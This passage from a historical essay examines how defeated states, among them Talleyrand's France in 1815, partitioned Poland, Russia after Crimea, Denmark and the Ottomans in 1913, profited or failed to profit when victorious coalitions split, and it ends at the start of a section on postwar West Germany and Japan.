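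On 5 October Talleyrand proposed that any prince could send delegates if he had a generally recognised right to his throne and had never given it up. The rule would have let in the king of Saxony, who was a prisoner of the allies, and shut out Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law, who was still king of Naples. Under the principle behind the rule, which Talleyrand called legitimacy, land belonged to its lawful ruler until he ceded it, and conquest alone gave nobody title to it. When the eight powers announced on 8 October that they were postponing the Congress, he got them to add that it would conform to "the principles of public law". The Prussians took this as an attack on their plans for Saxony.

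Pallain, the French editor of *The Correspondence of Prince Talleyrand and King Louis XVIII* (1881), calls legitimacy Talleyrand's "supreme expedient". In his preface he explains why it suited a defeated country. France could not appeal to the ideas of its own revolution against a coalition of monarchs, but it could appeal to hereditary right, which was the monarchs' best claim to their own thrones. If they kept Saxony from its king by right of conquest, they would weaken the rule that protected them. Pallain admired Talleyrand, but saw no need to believe that Talleyrand had given up his scepticism for the new doctrine.

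Talleyrand also presented himself as the protector of the smaller states. He told them about the dispute over procedure, and some of the German states met to support him. At the end of October he proposed that a general commission representing all the sovereigns direct the work of the Congress. The small states could have outvoted the great ones in such a commission, and the Four ignored the proposal. On 18 November the eight powers postponed the opening of the full Congress indefinitely, and Talleyrand hardly resisted. Webster thinks Talleyrand had seen that his position was hopeless and expected to gain more from Castlereagh and Metternich than from the small states.

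Talleyrand's third tactic was to ask for no land. He told Baron von Gagern, one of the Dutch delegates, that France demanded "nothing, absolutely nothing", beyond a fair distribution among the other powers. France could hardly have got territory in any case. But the disclaimer eased the fear that French armies would come back and stay, which was the chief obstacle to using France as an ally. If France wanted nothing for itself, Austria could accept its help without promising it German territory in return.

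These positions limited Talleyrand's options. He had made Saxony a matter of principle, so he could not easily join the side that wanted to abolish it. Webster believes that he might otherwise have struck a great bargain in December. Alexander had things to offer. He had been trying to marry his sister Anne to the duc de Berry, Louis's nephew, and his side later proposed moving the king of Saxony to a new kingdom on the left bank of the Rhine. A weak neighbour there would have suited France very well, but Talleyrand turned the idea down, and Louis supported him.

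Castlereagh made sure that France could not side with Russia. When he suspected Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, of dealing with the tsar over Saxony, he had the Duke of Wellington, then British ambassador in Paris, put pressure on the French government behind Talleyrand's back. By December Castlereagh and Metternich could be fairly sure that France would side with them, which weakened its bargaining position.

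### The secret treaty of 3 January 1815

Metternich approached Talleyrand formally on 16 December. Castlereagh was more careful because he feared that Russia and Prussia would use any open link with France as a reason to break off talks. But he agreed to a French member on a new committee counting the people in the disputed territories, because Talleyrand made this a condition of his continued support.

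The Four met in formal conference on 29 December, and Britain and Austria asked for Talleyrand to attend. The Prussians objected. Everyone understood that if he came in, Prussia would lose its hope of getting all of Saxony. Hardenberg then said that Prussia would regard a refusal to recognise its right to Saxony as equivalent to a declaration of war. Castlereagh answered that if such a temper prevailed, they were no longer deliberating as independent states and had better break up the Congress.

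Castlereagh had no authority to go further. On 27 November the British cabinet had instructed him not to involve the country in war over anything under discussion at Vienna. But on 1 January news arrived that Britain and the United States had made peace at Ghent, where Britain had dropped its demand for a Native buffer state. British troops in America could now come home. Castlereagh drafted a treaty himself, and he, Metternich and Talleyrand signed it on 3 January.

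The treaty was a defensive alliance of Britain, Austria and France. If anyone attacked the possessions of one of the three because of their joint proposals for completing the Peace of Paris, the other two would first try diplomacy and, if that failed, come to its aid. Each promised to have 120,000 infantry and 30,000 cavalry ready within six weeks. Britain could instead hire foreign soldiers, or pay £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman it failed to supply, up to £3.3 million a year in total. None could make a separate peace. They would invite Bavaria, Hanover and the Netherlands to join.

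Castlereagh modeled the new treaty on the treaty of Chaumont, in which the Four had allied against France ten months earlier. He also protected Britain against France by keeping the Peace of Paris as the basis for Europe's frontiers after any war, and by specifically guarding the Dutch acquisition of Belgium. France could therefore have fought a victorious war with 150,000 men and gained no territory, but signing the treaty had already given it standing among the powers.

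Talleyrand was delighted. His letter of 6 January to Louis, printed in *Mémoires du prince de Talleyrand*, describes the treaty as a result "so happy and, until recently, so improbable". He wrote that he still did not expect war, but he was already preparing for it. He had persuaded Castlereagh and Metternich to join him in asking the Ottoman Empire to create a diversion if war came, and he was considering whether to approach Sweden. Louis ratified the treaty and, on the night of 11 January, sent a courier to Toulouse to fetch General Ricard, whom he wanted in Vienna as quickly and secretly as possible.

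It is not clear whose idea the alliance was. King's Collections credits Talleyrand with proposing it. In Webster's account, Castlereagh wrote the draft himself, and Metternich and Talleyrand accepted it unchanged. Both may be true, since Talleyrand had wanted a link with Britain for months. Metternich's adviser Gentz had also sketched an alliance of the same three powers by late November, and a British minister, Bathurst, had written a paper in favour of an alliance with France. So several people among the victors wanted the French army on their side before Talleyrand got his treaty.

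The treaty's effect is easier to establish. When the Four met again, Castlereagh and Metternich refused to discuss Saxony until Talleyrand was present. Hardenberg privately told Castlereagh that he would yield. A few days later, Alexander asked Castlereagh directly about the rumours of an alliance, and Castlereagh's answer left him in little doubt that they were true. From then on, the Russian delegates worked hard for a settlement.

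The alliance probably wasn't the only reason Prussia gave way. Alexander had told the Emperor of Austria before the end of December that he wanted to finish everything amicably, and Hardenberg may have threatened war because he could see Russian support slipping away. But the Russians had been moving slowly towards a compromise, while the Prussians gave way within days of the threat of a French army. By the earlier test, France's strength was probably greater than the gap between the two sides, or at least Hardenberg could not rule this out.

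### What France gained from it

On 9 January the Four agreed to admit France, and three days later a committee of five held its first meeting. It became the real directing body of the Congress and met forty-one times before the closing conferences, while the committee of eight, which Talleyrand had insisted on in October, met nine times. Spain, which the Four had counted among the first-rank powers, was left out of the committee of five.

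France had to accept terms to join the inner committee. Under Castlereagh's memorandum of 9 January, France was bound by treaties that the victors had made with one another in 1813, while they were at war with it, and no arrangement for Saxony would depend on the consent of Saxony's king. Talleyrand agreed to this in writing. A week earlier he had been defending the principle that nobody could dispose of a lawful ruler's land without that ruler's consent. Webster observes that once Talleyrand was on the committee, he said no more about the rights of the small states or about a general congress.

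Talleyrand's new allies soon stopped agreeing with him. Castlereagh had used France to keep Prussia from taking all of Saxony, but he still wanted a strong Prussia and now resisted Austrian and French efforts to keep its share small. On 10 January Talleyrand complained to Louis XVIII that Castlereagh was still very fond of the Prussians. He added that Metternich, who a month earlier had thought 400,000 Saxons enough for Prussia, would now give it twice as many without a qualm. Talleyrand expected the settlement to protect legitimacy completely but the balance of power somewhat less well. Louis replied on the 19th that he had been very pleased the week before and was now uneasy.

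The powers settled the main terms by early February. Prussia took nearly three-fifths of Saxony's land, mostly in the thinly populated north, and about 860,000 people, roughly two-fifths of the population. The Saxon king kept the rest, including Dresden and Leipzig. Alexander kept most of the Duchy of Warsaw as his Polish kingdom. He gave Prussia the fortress of Thorn to help it accept the loss of Leipzig, and Castlereagh made Hanover and the Netherlands reduce their claims so that Prussia could have more land in the west.

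The alliance with France changed the settlement of Saxony considerably and that of Poland very little. Castlereagh had considered the Polish question lost by early December, before he turned to Talleyrand. The alliance also helped to put Prussia on the Rhine, next to France. Castlereagh wanted it there because he thought a small state in the Rhineland would fall under French influence. Pallain, writing ten years after Prussia beat France and united Germany, still defended the exchange. He argued that Prussia would have absorbed Saxony quickly because it was Protestant and next door, but needed half a century to assimilate the Rhineland, which was Catholic, distant and used to French administration. He may be right about the speed, but Talleyrand probably did not choose the exchange for that reason, since Prussia got the Rhineland because others refused it Saxony.

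Pallain also credits the treaty of 3 January with securing the frontiers of 1792. France already had those from the Peace of Paris, and in January 1815 none of the victors was asking for them back. The treaty did secure France a place in the negotiations, and it gave Talleyrand some hope of removing Murat from Naples. Castlereagh and Metternich had begun searching their archives for a way out of their promises to Murat. He gave them one by going to war with Austria in the spring, and the Congress returned Naples to the Bourbon king, Ferdinand.

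### Napoleon's return and the second peace

Napoleon landed in France on 1 March 1815 and won over the army that Talleyrand had pledged in January. Louis fled to Ghent. On 13 March the eight powers, with Talleyrand acting for his absent king, declared Napoleon an outlaw. On 25 March, less than twelve weeks after the secret treaty, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed the alliance of Chaumont, and each again promised 150,000 men against the ruler of France.

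Napoleon tried to reopen the split by sending Alexander a copy of the secret treaty, which he had found in the Paris archives. It proved that Britain and Austria had plotted against the tsar, but sending it made no difference. Webster thinks Alexander had known enough since January not to be surprised. Alexander also had a much stronger reason to overlook the treaty, since Napoleon, who had occupied Moscow, was back in Paris. Jervis describes this kind of restraint, in which fear of the old enemy stops the victors from pressing their disputes.

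France formally kept its place for a little longer. Talleyrand was eager to have Louis's name on the Final Act of the Congress, and on 9 June the French delegates initialled it as representatives of a great power, although Louis no longer governed France. Nine days later, Wellington and the Prussians beat Napoleon at Waterloo.

The second Peace of Paris, of 20 November 1815, was much harsher than the first. France lost several frontier districts, including the fortresses of Saarlouis and Landau and its part of Savoy. It had to pay 700 million francs and return the looted art. An allied army of 150,000 men under Wellington would occupy the north for up to five years, at an estimated cost to France of 150 million francs a year. Talleyrand had refused the terms in September, and the king replaced him with the duc de Richelieu, a former exile who had served Russia and was a friend of the tsar.

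France could have faced harsher terms. Prussian generals and several German states wanted to take large provinces from it, and the British cabinet was at first inclined to agree. Castlereagh and Wellington opposed them. Castlereagh argued that Britain would then have to defend Europe against "an irreconcilable and infuriated nation", and that once one state took land, all the others would claim compensation. Alexander wanted even milder terms than Castlereagh. Webster thinks France would have been dismembered if the British had joined the Prussians.

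Castlereagh also argued to his cabinet that if Britain insisted on harsh terms, Alexander would get the credit for saving France and gain too much influence in Paris. Richelieu did obtain some further reductions through Alexander. So the victors' distrust of one another still protected France in the autumn of 1815, although it had an occupying army on its soil and nothing to offer Britain or Russia in return. Its position was closer to Saxony's the winter before than to Talleyrand's.

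### Readmission in 1818

On the day of the second Peace of Paris, the Four also renewed their alliance in a treaty that dealt with France but did not include it. They promised to keep Napoleon and his family off the French throne and to meet at intervals to discuss the peace of Europe.

Richelieu then spent three years working to restore France's standing with the allies. Private creditors abroad had claimed 1,200 million francs for damage done by French armies, and he refused to consider such a sum. Britain and Russia supported him, and in April 1818 the parties settled on 240 million. Napoleon had made other countries pay for his wars and left little debt, so France could borrow what it needed from European bankers. The allies reduced the occupying army by 30,000 men in 1817. At Aix-la-Chapelle, in the autumn of 1818, they agreed to withdraw the rest two years early and invited France to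 join their meetings.

All four victors made the decision, and none of them was then seeking French troops against another. They publicly admitted France to the concert of great powers but privately confirmed their alliance against it in case it had another revolution. Richelieu knew about this and accepted it.

### Did Talleyrand split the coalition?

Pallain's preface makes the strongest case for Talleyrand, claiming that France now had two of the four great powers on its side and had divided Europe for its own benefit. Webster thinks that France got onto the directing committee mainly because the Four could not agree and were on the verge of war, and that Talleyrand's manoeuvres had little to do with it. The events of that autumn support Webster. From 30 September to the middle of December, Talleyrand argued from procedure and principle and appealed to the small states, but the Four kept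 him out of every discussion that mattered. They let him in within two weeks of Hardenberg's threat. Talleyrand's skill lay in making France an acceptable partner by the time two of the Four needed one.

As the first section noted, Davis holds that the coalition survived and took France back as a group. The historian Paul Schroeder's work supports a similar reading. He argues that the long wars had taught statesmen to accept limits on their ambitions that their eighteenth-century predecessors would have refused, and that the settlement lasted because they kept to those limits.

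The disagreement is partly about dates. A split among the victors explains why the Four admitted France on 9 January 1815, after three months of refusing, and why Prussia gave up half its demand. Goodwill among the victors doesn't explain either concession, since Austria and Britain had been content in October to leave France out and let Prussia have Saxony. The survival of the coalition explains nearly everything after these concessions, including why the secret treaty lapsed on 8 February once Prussia had come to terms, why the Four were allied again by 25 March, why Napoleon's copy of the treaty had no effect, and why all four invited France back in 1818. It also explains the mild peace of May 1814, without which Talleyrand would have had no army to pledge.

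Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, offers a third explanation of why the readmission lasted. He argues that the Vienna settlement enforced itself. The powers had drawn the map so that any serious attempt to change it would hurt states strong enough to stop it, and those with the power to upset it had gained enough from it to leave it alone. This explanation does not rely on Talleyrand's cunning, and Slantchev sees no need to assume that governments had come to want different things. Applied to France, it means that the victors took little risk in giving Louis's government a voice in 1818, because an enlarged Netherlands, Prussia on the Rhine and a strengthened Piedmont stood along its borders, and each would lose by a French advance.

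This view fits the privately renewed alliance better than Schroeder's does, since governments that had fully accepted common restraints would have needed the alliance less. It fits the crisis itself less well, because the Four came close to fighting before they had settled the borders. It also doesn't fully rule out rivalry as a factor in 1818. Richelieu's friendship with the tsar had worried Castlereagh since 1815, and a France left outside the concert might have allied with Russia alone. The British and Austrians therefore had some reason to prefer that France join all four powers.

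## Splits that came late or paid little: Poland, Russia, Denmark and the Ottoman Empire

France formed a secret alliance with two of the victors seven months after the peace of May 1814. The Balkan states that beat the Ottoman Empire began fighting one another only a month after making peace with it in 1913. Russia waited fourteen years after the Crimean War for a similar opening, and Poland waited more than a century after its neighbours had finished dividing it. Denmark's conquerors fell out in under two years, but Denmark gained nothing from their quarrel for another half-century.

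A short wait therefore did not guarantee a good result. Russia and the Ottomans still had armies when the victors split, and they took back what they wanted. Poland in 1790 and Denmark in 1866 depended on promises, which the victors later broke or cancelled.

| Defeated party | Defeat | Split | What it still held | What the victors offered | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | First partition, 1772 | Prussia against Russia and Austria, 1788–91 | A king, a parliament, a small army | Defensive alliance with Prussia, 1790 | No help in 1792, a second partition in 1793 |
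| Poland | Last partition, 1795 | Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia, 1914 | Its people, language and church, and self-rule in Austrian Galicia | Self-government (1914), a kingdom (1916) | Independence in 1918, after all three empires collapsed |
| Russia | 1856 | France at war with Prussia, 1870 | Its government, its army, nearly all its land | Prussian support | A navy on the Black Sea, 1871 |
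| Denmark | 1864 | Prussia against Austria, 1866 | A small independent kingdom | A vote in North Schleswig | Nothing until the vote of 1920 |
| Ottoman Empire | May 1913 | Bulgaria against Serbia and Greece, June 1913 | An army outside Constantinople | Nothing | Edirne and eastern Thrace |

### Poland and its Prussian ally, 1772–1795

In August 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of Poland-Lithuania, one of the largest states in Europe. Russian troops had spent four years fighting a Polish revolt, but Poland had not lost an ordinary war to the three powers. Meanwhile, Russia's victories over the Ottomans had alarmed Austria, and Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted the partition to keep the two from going to war. The three powers settled their quarrel by dividing up land from a country too weak to stop them, taking about a third of its territory and four to five million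 people.

Poland kept a king, a parliament called the Sejm, and an army of about 16,000 men. Russia had 300,000 soldiers, and Prussia and Austria had 200,000 each. The Russian ambassador had more say in Warsaw than the king did.

The powers that had partitioned Poland fell out in the late 1780s. Russia and Austria were fighting the Ottomans, Russia was also fighting Sweden, and Prussia had allied with Britain and the Netherlands to restrain them. In October 1788 the Prussian envoy offered the Sejm an alliance. Prussia expected a long, fruitless debate that would weaken Russian influence. Instead the Sejm welcomed the offer so warmly that Prussia reprimanded its envoy for letting things go too far.

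Prussia's real aim was to gain the port of Danzig (Gdańsk) and the fortress town of Thorn (Toruń), which it hoped Poland would give up in return for territory from another neighbour. When the Poles balked in early 1790, Austria suggested an alliance of its own, and Prussia dropped the demand. For a few weeks two powers were competing for an alliance with Poland, which got it better terms. Poland and Prussia signed an alliance on 29 March 1790, each promising to help the other against an invasion.

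Prussia's interest in the alliance lasted about four months. In July it made peace with Austria at Reichenbach, so it no longer needed Poland for a war in the south. In September the Sejm declared that nobody could give away Polish territory, which ended Prussia's hope of getting Danzig and Thorn by agreement. The next spring Britain and Prussia backed down from a confrontation with Russia, ending the quarrel that had made Poland useful.

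Meanwhile the Poles used the alliance as cover for reform. On 3 May 1791 the Sejm adopted a constitution that strengthened the government and made the throne hereditary. Frederick William II of Prussia congratulated them, but his minister Hertzberg thought the Poles had struck a fatal blow at the Prussian monarchy, because a strong Poland would ask for its lost provinces back.

Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792 and invaded Poland in May. When the reformer Ignacy Potocki went to Berlin to ask for the help Prussia had promised, the Prussians replied that the new constitution had changed Poland so much that the treaty no longer bound them. This was a poor excuse. *Northern and Eastern Europe 1787 1796*, an old general history, records that Frederick William himself had urged the Poles in late 1789 to settle their form of government as soon as possible, and that in January 1790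 his minister conveyed Prussia's approval of what they had done so far. Another minister, Schulenburg, admitted to Potocki that Prussia had never supported the constitution and had kept quiet about it so that the Poles would not make up with Russia.

In January 1793 Prussia and Russia signed a treaty for a second partition of Poland. Russia took about 250,000 square kilometres, and Prussia took 58,000, including Danzig and Thorn. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left.

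The same history suggests that Poland might have avoided all this by ceding the two towns when Prussia first asked. Some Polish reformers wanted to, and the British government advised it. The historian Szymon Askenazy, in his 1900 study of the alliance, also blamed Polish diplomacy more than Prussian greed, though most historians disagree with him. A concession may not have worked, since Prussia took far more than the two towns in 1793, as soon as it had a willing partner. Ceding them might have given Poland more time, but Prussia would still have feared a strong Poland.

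Poland's difficulty was that its ally, Prussia, wanted its land. Persia had nothing to gain by demolishing Athens, whereas Prussia could profit either by defending Poland or by helping Russia divide it. Dividing it was easier, and Russia was willing. Prussia had also given Poland nothing that it could not take back, so Poland could rely on the alliance only as long as Prussia had an interest in keeping it.

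### Russia and the Black Sea, 1856–1871

Russia lost much less in 1856. Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia had beaten it in the Crimean War, and the Treaty of Paris made it give up its warships and naval arsenals on the Black Sea and a strip of land near the Danube. The Ottomans accepted the same limits on the Black Sea but could keep a fleet just outside it. Two weeks later Britain, France and Austria signed a separate treaty to defend the settlement. Russia kept its government, its army and the rest of its territory, so it could wait for an opening.

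*The End of the Crimean System* (1961) describes how Russian diplomats tried to use almost every European dispute of the next fourteen years to get rid of the Black Sea clauses. France and Austria, two of the guarantors, went to war with each other in 1859. France had secured Russia's goodwill beforehand in a secret treaty, but the clauses stayed in force. In 1867 the Austrian minister Beust tried to win Russia over by suggesting that the powers revise them. Gorchakov, the Russian foreign minister, had proposed in November 1866 that Russia simply renounce the clauses, but the ministers of war and finance objected that the army, the fleet and the treasury could not stand a war, and the tsar gave way.

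Russia's chance came when Prussia and its German allies invaded France in the summer of 1870. Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, needed Russia to keep Austria from joining the French, and in September he told the Russians he would not oppose them over the Black Sea. On 31 October Gorchakov sent the powers a circular announcing that the tsar no longer considered himself bound by the Black Sea terms. In the translation printed in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*, he argued that fifteen years had shown the neutral sea to be "no more than a theory", because Turkey, France and Britain could all gather fleets close to Russia's undefended coast.

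Bismarck thought Gorchakov had moved too soon. He had asked for a few weeks' delay, until Prussia had finished with France and could give better support. Gorchakov answered that the moment had come for Prussia to act on the goodwill it had so often expressed, and added that Prussia had raised the matter first. Bismarck wrote in the margin that he had certainly not done so in that form. But he told his officials that Prussia could not oppose Russia on the substance, because Tsar Alexander II alone had kept Austria from turning against Prussia, and Prussia had little interest in the treaty of 1856. The concession would repay Russia for that help and would hurt Britain and the Ottomans far more than Prussia.

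That left Britain almost alone. The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 19 November called the Russian move "a startling event", and several London newspapers talked of war. The Ottoman government, which the clauses existed to protect, took the news calmly. Colleagues told the British foreign secretary, Granville, that Dover Castle could not hold off a single ironclad. But his envoy to Prussian headquarters, Odo Russell, gave Bismarck the impression that Britain would fight. This dismayed the prime minister, Gladstone, who said it "had not the slightest foundation". Bismarck proposed a conference, so Granville thought the bluff had worked.

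The conference met in London in January 1871. Russia first joined the other powers in declaring that no state could free itself from a treaty without its partners' consent. The other powers then gave their consent in the treaty of 13 March, which removed the limits on the Russian and Ottoman navies and gave the sultan more freedom to let friendly warships through the Straits.

*Russia initiated the repeal of the Black Sea neutralization*, on the website of Russia's state-run Presidential Library, treats the repeal as a triumph of diplomacy. Gorchakov's timing was good, but he had proposed the same step in 1866, when his colleagues thought it too dangerous. The war of 1870 made it safe by removing France, the only guarantor with a large army to have fought Russia. Unlike Talleyrand's France, Russia had little need of a victor's invitation. Prussia had not fought in the Crimea, and it helped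 mostly by refusing to join a protest. Any count of such splits depends partly on whether cases like this are treated as a coalition falling out.

### Denmark and the promised vote, 1864–1920

Denmark's victors fell out sooner and it had a written promise, but Denmark still did worse. In 1864 Prussia and Austria defeated it and took the duchies of Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg. Northern Schleswig was mostly Danish-speaking. The victors ruled the duchies together until they divided the administration in 1865, and in June 1866 they went to war over the duchies and the leadership of Germany. Prussia won in seven weeks, too quickly for Denmark, a small neutral kingdom, to have made much difference.

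Denmark's cause came up in the peace talks because Napoleon III of France, who was mediating, took an interest in it. Under Article 5 of the Peace of Prague, Austria transferred its rights in Schleswig and Holstein to Prussia on condition that the people of northern Schleswig could rejoin Denmark if they freely voted to do so. The article did not set a date for the vote or define the area's boundary.

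Prussia did discuss the matter with Denmark over the next two years, but it asked for guarantees for the German minority that the Danes would not give, and the talks lapsed. In 1870 France tried to draw Denmark into its war with Prussia. The Danes waited to see how the fighting went, and France lost so quickly that joining it would have been ruinous. With Napoleon III gone, nobody who had a say in the treaty still cared about the vote. In 1878 Germany and Austria-Hungary, which were about to become allies, agreed to cancel it.

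They were entitled to do this in the narrow legal sense, because Denmark had never signed the Peace of Prague. Austria had been a party to the promise but had no reason to enforce it, and once it wanted German friendship, it could easily give up a clause about someone else's territory. The treaty mentioned Denmark, whereas the peace of 1783 had not mentioned the Iroquois, but Denmark was no more able than they were to enforce the terms.

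The Danes of North Schleswig kept their hopes up for another forty years. Prussian officials made German the language of nearly all school lessons in 1888. The Danes ran their own associations for books, schooling and elections, sent some of their children to Denmark to study, and kept electing a Danish member to the German parliament. In the First World War they had to serve in the German army, and thousands of them died.

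Denmark stayed neutral in the First World War. After Germany lost, the victors used the Treaty of Versailles to require a vote in Schleswig. In February 1920 about three-quarters of voters in the northern zone chose Denmark, and in March about four-fifths in the zone to the south chose Germany. Denmark recovered less than half of Schleswig and none of Holstein. It regained this land because a later coalition defeated Germany. The 1866 split between Prussia and Austria, which had defeated Denmark, contributed only a principle that the Danes could cite.

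### The Ottomans return to Edirne, 1913

In October 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire and drove it out of nearly all its European territory. The Bulgarians got within about forty kilometres of Constantinople before the Ottoman army stopped them at the fortified Çatalca line. In January 1913 a group of officers and politicians seized power, partly because the government seemed ready to surrender Edirne, a former capital that was still holding out. The city fell in March anyway, and the Ottomans ceded it in the Treaty of London on 30 May.

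The victors could not agree about Macedonia. Bulgaria thought Serbia and Greece had taken more than their share, and on the night of 29 June its army attacked both. Romania soon invaded Bulgaria from the north. Bulgaria had moved nearly all its troops west, leaving about 4,000 men around Edirne. The Ottomans, who had between 200,000 and 250,000, marched into the city almost unopposed around 21 July, less than eight weeks after giving it up.

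Bulgaria was already losing, so Serbia and Greece had not needed to promise the Ottomans anything. The great powers told the Ottomans to withdraw to the line they had accepted in London, but none sent troops to enforce this, and Bulgaria recognised the new frontier in September. The Ottomans had not relied on anyone's promises, so no partner could abandon them. But they regained only the land Bulgaria had left unguarded. Serbia and Greece kept Macedonia, Thessaloniki and most of Epirus because they had armies there.

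The Ottoman case depended on holding the Çatalca line, though it looks like the easiest of the four. If the Bulgarians had taken Constantinople in November 1912, the Ottomans would have had no army close enough to take advantage when the victors fell out eight months later.

### The bidding for the Poles, 1914–1918

The powers that had divided Poland took much longer to turn on one another. Prussia and Austria reluctantly sent troops into Russia with Napoleon in 1812 and fought each other in 1866, but neither war divided the three powers for long, partly because they all wanted to keep the Poles down. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, and most of the fighting on that front took place on Polish land.

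Each side had prepared its approach to the Poles. Bakhturina's study of Russia's August 1914 proclamation to the Poles, *Воззвание Великого князя Николая Николаевича к полякам 1 (14) августа 1914 г*, describes how Austrian intelligence officers helped the Polish socialist Józef Piłsudski set up legal rifle clubs from 1910. Piłsudski wanted to join Russian Poland to Austria-Hungary, where Poles had the most political rights. On 5 August 1914 the German foreign minister reported that German troops were carrying proclamations of Poland's liberation in their pockets.

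The Russian ministers met a week later. They were astonished at how loyal their own Polish subjects had been, and decided to thank them by telegram. They also approved an appeal to the Poles, which they wanted to publish just before Russian troops entered Polish lands abroad. The appeal, signed by the army's commander, Grand Duke Nikolai, described a future Poland reunited "under the Russian sceptre", with freedom of religion and language and with self-government. Bakhturina points out that it was mainly addressed to Poles in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia was therefore making its promise mainly to people whose support it did not yet have.

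The offer sounded larger abroad. *Poland a Nation*, a London correspondent's report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, called it the tsar's promise of "complete autonomy". The tsar had approved the text but not signed it, and his ministers had put no autonomy law into effect by the time the Germans took Warsaw in August 1915.

Historians disagree about how much the appeal achieved. S. S. Oldenburg, an early historian of the reign, credited it with keeping recruits in Russian Poland away from Piłsudski's legions. Anita Prażmowska thinks it disappointed the Poles, because their leaders saw no real sign that the tsar would grant autonomy. Some Russian historians call it far-sighted, because neither Germany nor Austria-Hungary could promise a reunited Poland without offering land that belonged to its ally.

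On 5 November 1916 the German and Austrian emperors announced an independent Polish kingdom, but they planned to form it from land taken from Russia and left its borders for later. They wanted soldiers, and very few Poles volunteered. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were already conscripting Polish men, so they had little need to make concessions in return for Polish manpower, as Thebes had done for that of Athens. They wanted goodwill and extra volunteers, and their offers were correspondingly vague.

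Still, each bid made it harder for the other side to offer less. After the tsar fell, Russia's new government accepted in March 1917 that Poland should be independent, though in a military union with Russia. That summer most of Piłsudski's soldiers refused an oath of loyalty to the German alliance, and the Germans imprisoned him. In February 1918 Germany and Austria-Hungary promised the Polish-claimed district of Chełm to Ukraine in exchange for grain, and so lost most of their remaining Polish support.

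Poland became independent in November 1918 because both sides of the split had lost. Germany had beaten Russia, and the western Allies had then beaten Germany and Austria-Hungary. A Russian victory would probably have left the Poles with a self-governing province under the tsar, and a German victory with a small dependent kingdom. No Polish leader could have planned on all three empires collapsing within two years.

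### What lasts through a long wait

The Russians and the Ottomans could use a split among the victors because they still had governments and armies that could act within days. After 1795 the Poles had neither. In 1797 the partitioning powers agreed in a secret article to stop using the kingdom's name, so that nothing would revive its memory. The Poles kept what individuals and families could carry on, such as their language, Catholic worship and farms.

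Their rulers tried hard to change this. After the rising of 1830 the tsar took away the constitution of his part of Poland. In the accompanying manifesto, reprinted in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*, he complained that the rebels "ceased not one moment to dream of a separation". Prussia set up a commission in 1886 to buy Polish estates and settle Germans on them. It bought most of its land from Germans instead, because Polish cooperative banks lent money to Polish buyers, which gave sellers an alternative. By 1914 it had settled around 22,000 families, too few to change the population of the province of Posen much.

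The partition also gave the Poles some protection, because no one government controlled them all. From the 1860s Austria let the Poles of Galicia run their own schools, universities and provincial parliament, and Poles who could not publish or organise in Russia could do so in Kraków. When the empires fell, the new Polish state drew trained officials from Galicia and officers from Poles who had served in the three empires' armies. The Danes of North Schleswig had an even better refuge in Denmark, where the Danish language and state continued as before.

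Population size mattered at least as much as loyalty to the old country. Settlers soon outnumbered the Ohio nations, but neither Germans nor Russians ever outnumbered the Poles across most of central Poland, so the Poles could lose several opportunities and still be there for the next.

A large and determined population can still fail to benefit when the victors fall. The Ukrainians of eastern Galicia had their own language, church and political parties, and they declared a state in November 1918, within days of Austria's collapse. By the following summer the Polish army had defeated them. Poland had more officers and officials, as well as French support.

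These cases also make waiting look more promising than it is, because people notice the losers that came back. Many defeated peoples lost their language or scattered before their conquerors fell out, and histories of recovery omit them. Even for the Poles, 119 years passed between the last partition and the war of 1914, and nobody who had lost the country lived to see it restored.

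## West Germany and Japan, 1945–1960

Only about five years after Germany and Japan lost the Second World War, some of the victors wanted their help. Germany surrendered unconditionally in May 1945, and Japan announced its surrender in August. By September 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was urging Britain and France to put Germans back into uniform. In Japan the Americans had already ordered the government to set up an armed police force, which an American general wanted to organise into four divisions.

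In 1945 both countries had less to bargain with than France had in 1814. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took over the government of Germany, abolished its armed forces, and divided the country and its capital, Berlin, among themselves. Poland and the Soviet Union took the German land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers. In March 1946 the occupiers agreed to hold German industry to roughly half its 1938 level and to remove surplus factories as reparations. Japan kept its emperor and its ministries, but they answered to General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the occupation. He disbanded the army and navy, and his staff drafted a constitution in which Japan renounced war and promised never to maintain armed forces. An American reparations mission proposed sending much of Japan's heavy industry to the Asian countries it had invaded.

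The victors' coalition broke up largely over Germany. The Soviet Union was taking industrial equipment from its own zone as reparations and wanted more from the Ruhr, the coal and steel district in the British zone. Britain and the United States were paying to feed the people in their zones and wanted German industry to start earning again. They merged their zones in 1947, and in June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency there. The Soviet Union responded by blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin for almost a year. In 1949 the three western zones became the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany), and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic (East Germany).

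### What the rivals still wanted

West Germany had about fifty million people, the Ruhr, and a great many men who had fought the Soviet army. It was also where the West would have to fight. Part of its eastern border ran along the Elbe, far to the east of the Rhine. If NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states had formed in 1949, could make a stand only on the Rhine, it would lose West Germany and part of the Netherlands at the outset. Defending Western Europe from the start would be hard without German soldiers. According to *Minutes of a Private Conference*, a record of the foreign ministers' talks in New York in September 1950 published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Acheson reminded his two colleagues that both of them had argued for such a defence in May.

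Japan's main asset was its location. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the American-led forces defending the South relied on ports, airfields and workshops in Japan. John Foster Dulles, whom President Truman had put in charge of the Japanese peace treaty, reported in an annex to a letter that Japan had supplied about $200 million worth of goods and services over seven months, including vehicle repairs, chartered ships, dock labour and rail transport (Dulles, 1951, *The Consultant to the Secretary (Dulles) to the Secretary of State*).

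The Americans also wanted to keep Japan's industry out of Communist hands. In January 1951 Dulles told a congressional committee what might follow if they failed (Allison 1951, *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Consultant (Allison)*). A neutral Japan was not enough for them, because they doubted it would stay neutral.

### Adenauer's two memoranda

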